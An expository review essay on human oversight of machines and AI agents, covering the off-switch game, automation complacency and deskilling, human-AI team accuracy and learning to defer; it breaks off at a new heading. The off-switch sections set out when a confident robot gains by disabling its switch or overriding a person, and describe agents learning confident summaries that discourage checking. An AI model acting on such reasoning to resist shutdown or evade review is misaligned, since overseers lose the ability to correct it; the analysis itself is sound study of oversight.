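*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to treat a person's opposition as evidence. It starts from a worry about machines that pursue a fixed goal. A robot that must fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on its own survival.

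In their game, the robot's objective is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working, because her decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot is uncertain about.

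Now suppose she makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of waiting equals 2, the value of acting, when e = 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1.

The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own probability of being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equal, any robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the person errs less often than it would. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance that the person will make a mistake is enough reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied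 toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

Higher stakes make deferring more attractive. If the robot believes an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, it should defer to anyone who errs in less than about 34% of cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not use a flat error rate themselves. They assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and give the probability that a person allows an action worth U as:

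1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. This model is more favorable to human judgment than a flat error rate, because her mistakes mostly occur where they do little harm. It may underestimate the errors of someone who has to assess a rare and unfamiliar danger.

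Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Such a robot will defer more but do less good, and the researchers found that this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

In the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the off switch, an important limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

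*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects to the mathematics of the original analysis, which treats the person's mistakes as noise of a particular form and assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. The reply models the person as a rational player whose preferences are drawn at random, and so works out the robot's best choice for other beliefs and kinds of error. The result is more general, but the main idea is the same.

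A more serious objection, from Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), is that the robot's incentive to obey depends on its designers having given it a sound model of what people might want. If they left out some kind of harm, the robot could be certain that a harmful action was valuable and treat a person's attempt to stop it as a mistake. The design error would then remove the robot's reason to respect the off switch, which is meant to protect people from such errors.

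Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point about what he calls fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to consult them, even if its conclusions are still wrong. In the example, the machine's confidence would rise from 60% towards 100%, and the error rate it would tolerate in people would fall towards zero.

The incentive can fail even when the person reasons perfectly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues show that a robot may still avoid shutdown if it can see something she can't. The robot might be right to refuse, as Auto-GCAS is right to ignore a pilot's reflex, but she can't tell whether it is right or just overconfident.

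All these objections arise because the robot in the game obeys only as long as it calculates that obedience will be worthwhile. The paddle switch in an F-16 works regardless of what the software has calculated. Engineers can give other machines a similar switch, provided the machine can't tamper with it, but the game is mainly about machines that can tamper with their switches.

### Hedwig

The coding agent Hedwig keeps its most important limits outside the model that does the work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Respondents' most common worry was that subtle bugs would get past review.

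Hedwig adjusts how often it asks its user based on the user's past responses. When its language model proposes an action, a separate program first checks it against hard constraints, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder. A statistical classifier then scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the edit, whether it affects security and how often the user has refused similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for the user to inspect later. The agent stopped to ask only when an action scored below 0.20.

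Either side can change the level of autonomy, because every approval or refusal adjusts the classifier. Five approvals of edits to one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, and three refusals on another make it more likely to ask. The user can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to a public interface, without losing what Hedwig has learned about the others.

The threshold of 0.20 gives the agent a lot of freedom. If the score is a fair estimate of the probability that the user would approve, Hedwig will carry out an action that the user has a 75% chance of rejecting and tell her afterwards. By Horvitz's rule, this makes sense only if the harm of an unwanted edit is at most a third of the benefit of a wanted one, both measured against asking first. Hedwig also treats past approvals as grounds for acting without permission, which Tang and colleagues' rules for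 proactive agents forbid.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with invented users, one cautious and one permissive. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which received the same preferences in written instructions. Another language model judged which of the 11 file changes needed a check-in, and picked four for the cautious user. Hedwig checked in six times, including on all four of those changes, while Claude Code checked in only on two of the four. For the permissive user, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did.

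These are single runs with no real users, and Hedwig had already been trained on the invented users' decisions when they began. A separate illustration with the same kinds of user raises doubts about what the classifier learned. Under the researchers' sign convention, the cautious user's history made risky types of change count more in favour of automatic approval, and the permissive user's history did the opposite. The difference between six check-ins and four may therefore be due less to the learned weights than to a separate rule that skips some checks on low-risk plans for anyone who has approved at least 90% of past proposals.

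## What happens to people who mostly supervise?

The less often a coding agent such as Hedwig stops to ask, the more time its user spends watching it work in case something goes wrong. Power station operators and airline pilots have done this kind of job for decades, and psychologists have studied how well they do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for the person who remains. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls ran a process and an operator watched them. Her argument has six steps:

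1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. She has to watch the controls and take over when they can't cope.
2. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct back and forth. An expert who has only watched for long enough may control the plant like a novice.
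3. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results.
4. Understanding the current state of a plant takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do this.
5. People are bad at watching for rare events, so the operator may not notice the fault.
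6. When she does take over, something unusual is probably wrong. She therefore needs more skill than average, just when she has less.

Bainbridge saw a further problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't verify each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

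Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies, which support some of its steps better than others. For the fifth step, she cited Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when its hand made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and just over a quarter after that. The decline is real, but it doesn't justify Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible".

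In a 2014 study of fading skills, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. These results support Bainbridge's third step more than her second.

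### Missed faults and slow recovery

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults the software missed.

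*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about a version with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the software always caught the same number, either 14 or 9. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. People in the second group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while those in the first group continued to miss many more. Whether the software caught 14 or 9 made no significant difference to the first group, so people seem to have responded to its consistency more than to its accuracy.

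In both groups, the software caught about 72% of faults on average. A person who catches 80% of the rest raises the total to about 94%, while one who catches 30% raises it to only about 80%.

The gap between the groups in the 1993 study was clear after about 20 minutes, but it disappeared when people only had to watch the gauges, which they did very efficiently. Boredom therefore can't be the main explanation. People with several jobs seem to have shifted their attention away from the one the software was handling. This could be sensible if the software misses only two faults in 16, but it is harder to defend if the software misses seven.

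A person who notices a failure still has to recover from it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was happening around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss of awareness was most likely caused by the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

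### Does more automation make recovery worse?

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined experiments of this kind. Few of the original studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked each study's conditions by amount of automation and by result, then calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it shows no consistent trend.

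| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlations show how consistently a measure changed, but not by how much. A study in which recovery took one second longer counts the same as one in which it took a minute longer, if both differences were statistically significant. Results also varied widely between studies. Endsley and Kiris's experiment has a correlation of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness, but in Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, awareness tended to rise with automation (+0.60) and recovery hardly changed.

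In six studies that crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting the action, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. This may be because people understand a situation better if they have to choose what to do about it. But only two of the six studies measured recovery, and both came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, which also took part in the meta-analysis. One of them was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The −0.90 is therefore weak evidence for a general rule, though it is a good reason to test the boundary further.

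Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and only three studies used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling faults, and their situation awareness improved.

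Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. ("DOA" means degree of automation, and "lumberjack" refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder.) A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer support kept working, so it is unsurprising that crews with more support coped at least as well. Jamieson and Skraaning had measured awareness by asking which readings mattered most, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. With only eight crews for each order of the conditions, the experiment might also have missed a real effect on performance.

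Because of the first of these objections, the result doesn't refute the meta-analysis. It is some evidence against the broader fear that automation makes people worse at handling faults in the plant itself. But the experiment was short and tested practised professionals, so it couldn't show what years of watching would do to their skills. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is an open question.

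### Taking back the wheel

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to respond when they suddenly had to take over from an automated car. The overall average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

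These times usually end when the driver brakes or steers, but she may not be driving well by then. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

The average is also a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers with no reason to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. If a car allowed only five seconds, some of them would have to respond much faster than they chose to in that study. Urgency would speed them up, but it could make them act before they understood what was happening on the road.

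Some delay in taking over is unavoidable in a Level 3 car, but a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether partial automation changes workload and how often drivers look away from the road.

### Doctors without their AI

Take-over studies measure awareness, which people can lose and regain within minutes. Skill fades more slowly, and few researchers have measured that decline among professionals who use machine-learning systems. The best-known attempt is in colonoscopy, where a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

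Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 after it. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

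The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that something else might have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

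The examinations with AI partly support this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also less than the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that smaller gap. If doctors had lost only unaided skill, one would expect them to find adenomas with AI at least as often as before. Heavier workloads could have lowered both rates, but so could deskilling if the software gave these doctors little help. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, though long enough to get into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. A better test would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI and then have all of them work unaided.

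### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and that current designs make this worse. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's reasoning, tools and changes of plan, and approving some of its actions. The agent produces this material faster than she can review it.

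The argument is a chain, and the evidence for its links differs:

| Step | Main evidence | How direct is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't keep up, so they rely on shortcuts | Developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its stated plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests | Direct, but early |
| Watching reduces awareness | Experiments with simulated flight and other control tasks | By analogy with other automation |
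| Long use of AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Studies of people using AI for other work, and users' own accounts | Partly direct for AI use, by analogy for overseeing agents |
| Users with weaker skills approve more bad work | Failures to monitor or recover from other automation | By analogy |
| Training on these approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them | Speculative |

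Mitchell and colleagues support the third step with a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study doesn't show that these people became worse at spotting a model's mistakes. They may have had less thinking to do while the model did part of the writing.

In the last step, a problem for individual users would become a problem with the technology. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer trains on that approval as a success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Later users would then find errors harder to notice, and their approvals would be even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility. It depends on developers training on approvals without checking them against a better measure of quality, so developers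 could break it without changing anything about the user.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their faults. The flight simulator experiments give limited support to this argument. After two hours of practice, people with a consistent machine still didn't watch it as well as the other participants watched theirs, but two hours is too short to show much about how people adapt over years.

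Another objection is that better explanations and records will let users see what they need. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but argue that people rarely read them closely and may trust an agent more just because it offers an explanation. They also worry that while an experienced programmer who uses an agent may lose a skill, a beginner may never acquire it. This is the same concern as the one about the next generation of plant operators, and a study of experts, such as the Polish doctors, can't test it.

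The argument lacks a study that follows people for months as they oversee agents and measures how many planted errors they catch at the start and at the end.

### Practice, rotation and forced engagement

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

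Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a brief return to manual work in 1996, again with a flight simulator. People were poor at catching the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. The experiment was too short to show how often people would have to repeat the manual work.

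Switching between manual and automated work also seems to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of each. They found no lasting drop in performance when people resumed a task, although each version of the experiment had only six participants.

Evidence for rotation goes back to Mackworth, who found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. For people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI. They draw on research in other settings and did not test these proposals on people overseeing agents.

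It is hard to force people to engage. Plant managers have long made operators write down readings, but as Bainbridge observed, people can copy a number without noticing what it is. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested stronger methods on 199 people who used an AI's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With these methods, people accepted wrong advice less often than when the advice just came with explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a company that designs for satisfaction might remove them.

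Making people decide for themselves can also cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators with a computer aid still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's decisions. Operators and computer together performed worse than operators working alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving users a break or more training if they miss them. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors partly avoid this problem if users know that the tests exist and the software reveals each error right after the test. The tests also give an employer a record of every planted error a worker missed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and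 that managers could use the results to judge workers' performance instead of helping them.

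## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

Even a supervisor who misses many of a machine's errors may catch enough to improve the result. Whether the pair does "better" depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for a pair that outperforms the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for a pair that outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

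Reports of augmentation can be mistaken for evidence of synergy. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The AI helped the physicians, but it might have scored more than 75% by itself, so these two figures don't establish synergy.

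### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person and a machine each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The machine judges 85 patients correctly and the person 80, and both are wrong on the same 5.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 70 | 15 |
| Machine wrong | 10 | 5 |

The person and the machine disagree about 25 patients. If they always settled on the right answer, they would be right on 95 patients. If they tossed a coin each time, they would be right on an average of 82.5, made up of the 70 they both get right and half of the 25. That is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, they have to settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly.

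The upper limit of 95 depends on how much their errors overlap, so *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyzes the correlation between errors as well as the two accuracies. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 3 patients and the limit would be 97. If the person was also wrong about all 15 patients the machine got wrong, she could add nothing. The limit also assumes only two possible answers. With more, a pair may arrive at an answer that neither had proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

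### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations, so they could compare experiments that scored performance in different ways.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
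| The same, when deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, then, combining people and AI produced augmentation but no synergy. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine details that AI fills in well. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

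The last two rows may reflect how well people judge the AI's advice. One experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it can't.

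The average loss should be read with some caution. Using the better of the two measured solo scores as the benchmark slightly favours the solo side, because luck helps decide which score is higher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also notes that most of the systems were simple classifiers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone show no overall effect.

### Results with stronger models

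The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. But the two analyses share few studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

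Synergy was greater in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This resembles Allen's fixed division of subtasks, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis used. The finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for synergy between GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The tasks included answering general knowledge questions, answering questions about long documents and detecting deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority vote. A program that chose between their answers based on each side's confidence reached 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a program that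 always chose the correct answer when either side had it would have reached about 78%. The program achieved almost none of this gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly on questions where the AI was wrong.

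These participants were not specialists, but doctors have shown a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI assessed each case separately, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, against 75% with conventional resources. This was more augmentation than in the first trial, but the AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the clinicians who worked with it was not statistically significant, so the trial shows neither synergy nor a clear loss.

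People and language models do sometimes perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working alone. Both the people and the model had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. The result is unlikely to depend on which people took part, but the experiment used only three sequences of customer demand, and other sequences might favour the model.

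### Advice or an independent second opinion?

In the 100-case example, the pair can fail to beat the machine because the person rejects good advice or accepts bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. At these rates, the pair in the example would get about 83 cases right (70 + 0.34 × 15 + 0.80 × 10), two fewer than the machine.

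Berger and colleagues compared giving advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and opposed it in 47% of those where it was wrong. This procedure beat giving advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. In the example, it would be right about 85.4 patients, barely more than the machine alone.

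The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also does worse than advice when the AI is wrong, because the second person often makes the same mistake. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

### Learning to defer

Another approach is to train the machine to decide which cases to pass to a person. Earlier systems passed a case to a person when they were unsure of it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the decision should also depend on how well the person would do, an approach they called learning to defer. Suppose a model often misses melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor misses them even more often, the model should give its own answer despite its uncertainty.

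Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which gives answers, together with a rejector, which decides who answers. The aim is to minimize the errors of the whole system:

system error = P(machine answers and is wrong) + P(machine passes and person is wrong)

The best rule is to pass a case to the person when she is at least as likely to be right as the machine. If the machine is 70% likely to be right, it should keep a case that the person would get right 60% of the time and pass one that she would get right 80% of the time. The Carnegie Mellon assembly robots compared expected times in a similar way. The software learns the rule by treating "pass" as one more possible answer. During training, it gets credit for the correct answer and also for passing any case that the person got right.

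Training the two parts together lets the machine specialize in what the person does badly. Suppose 60 of every 100 scans are type A and the other 40 are type B. A simple model can learn only one type well, and the person is right on 95% of type A and 60% of type B.

| | Right on type A | Right on type B | Machine alone | Best division with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to be accurate alone | 90% | 60% | 78 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
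| Model trained with the person in mind | 60% | 90% | 72 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

In both rows, the person takes type A. The second model is worse alone but makes a much better partner.

The training data must include cases with known correct answers and the expert's own decision on each. Hospitals, for instance, may have the doctor's diagnosis but no biopsy to confirm it. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, which makes the data easier to collect but may misrepresent the particular person who receives the cases.

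Mozannar and Sontag's method also assumes that the cases and the expert's behaviour stay the same after training. But the expert may improve, leave the job, or lose skill and vigilance because the machine now does most of the work. If her accuracy on type A fell from 95% to 70%, the second pair's score would drop from 93 to 78, and the machine would keep passing her those scans. The machine's accuracy also changes whenever its developers retrain it. Once in use, the system records her decisions only on the cases it passes to her, so it can't detect whether she has improved on the others. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies how to learn continuously while the available experts change.

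### Explanations raise agreement

If a person makes the final decision, the machine could explain its advice to help her judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had reported that explanations improved team performance in tasks where the AI alone would have done even better. They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions.

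In the beer task, people scored 82% alone, the AI 84%, and the pair 89% when the AI showed only its answer and confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, the pair scored 88%. Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone in all three tasks, but explanations didn't significantly improve the pairs' scores in any of them. In the beer and law-school tasks, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more likely to agree with it, which helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

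*AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. The two findings are compatible because, if an AI is much more accurate than its user, anything that makes her agree with it more often will raise her score, even if she is no better at detecting its errors.

A clearer account of an agent's work may not help people judge that work more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent, gives users of its work. Twelve people found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

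### Better machines, worse teams

People can learn from experience when to trust a machine, but an update to the machine may make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and she has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She then accepts bad advice that the old version would not have given.

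In one experiment, people played a game in which they inspected objects for defects with help from an AI. Accepting the AI's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and players could learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some players. They earned more if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than players whose AI had stayed at 80%.

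The payments show how this can happen. A player who has learned exactly when the old version errs accepts the AI's answer for 80 objects in 100 and earns 320 cents. Suppose the new version's 15 errors all fall among those 80. Until she notices, she gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents.

Ordinary retraining can greatly change which errors a model makes. In one study, researchers trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, then retrained it on 25 times as much data. It became more accurate but kept only 40% of the old version's correct answers. The researchers propose penalizing new errors during training. This could often prevent many new errors with little loss of accuracy, but preventing nearly all of them reduced accuracy more.

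### When the machine is far ahead

As a machine improves, it leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. Suppose the machine in the 100-case example now gets 99 patients right, while the person still gets 80 right, including two-thirds of those the machine gets wrong. They disagree about roughly 20 patients, and on average she is right about fewer than one of them. Even if she corrected every error she could, she would cancel the benefit by wrongly overruling the machine in one in 30 of the disagreements where it was right. Any strong case for keeping her must then rest on something other than average accuracy.

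One reason to keep people involved is that someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome before accuracy means much. Xu and colleagues argue that people are needed to judge whether an AI's behaviour matches what people want, particularly in unfamiliar situations. But a person doesn't always have to review each case. For example, scientists set the criteria for Curiosity's rock-picking software in advance and left the individual choices to the machine.

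Accountability can also justify keeping a person involved, even if the pair is less accurate than the machine alone. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. But in the original example, using the machine as an adviser led to about two more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients than using it alone. Accountability is also less useful if the person who signs off can't tell good advice from bad.

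Keeping a person involved may justify the extra errors she introduces if she catches rare failures that are harmful enough. Two more errors per 100 cases is 200 per 10,000. If the machine makes one disastrous mistake in 10,000 cases and the person catches half of such mistakes, keeping her is worthwhile only if a disaster does more harm than 400 ordinary errors. If she catches one in ten, a disaster has to do more harm than 2,000 ordinary errors.

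## Does approving each action keep a person in charge of an AI agent?

A person who catches rare disasters may be worth keeping even if she adds some ordinary errors. The same reasoning supports making coding agents stop for permission. An agent may ask to run hundreds of harmless commands and one that wipes a database, and the permission prompt protects the database only if the user notices the dangerous one.

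### How a coding agent and its user share the work

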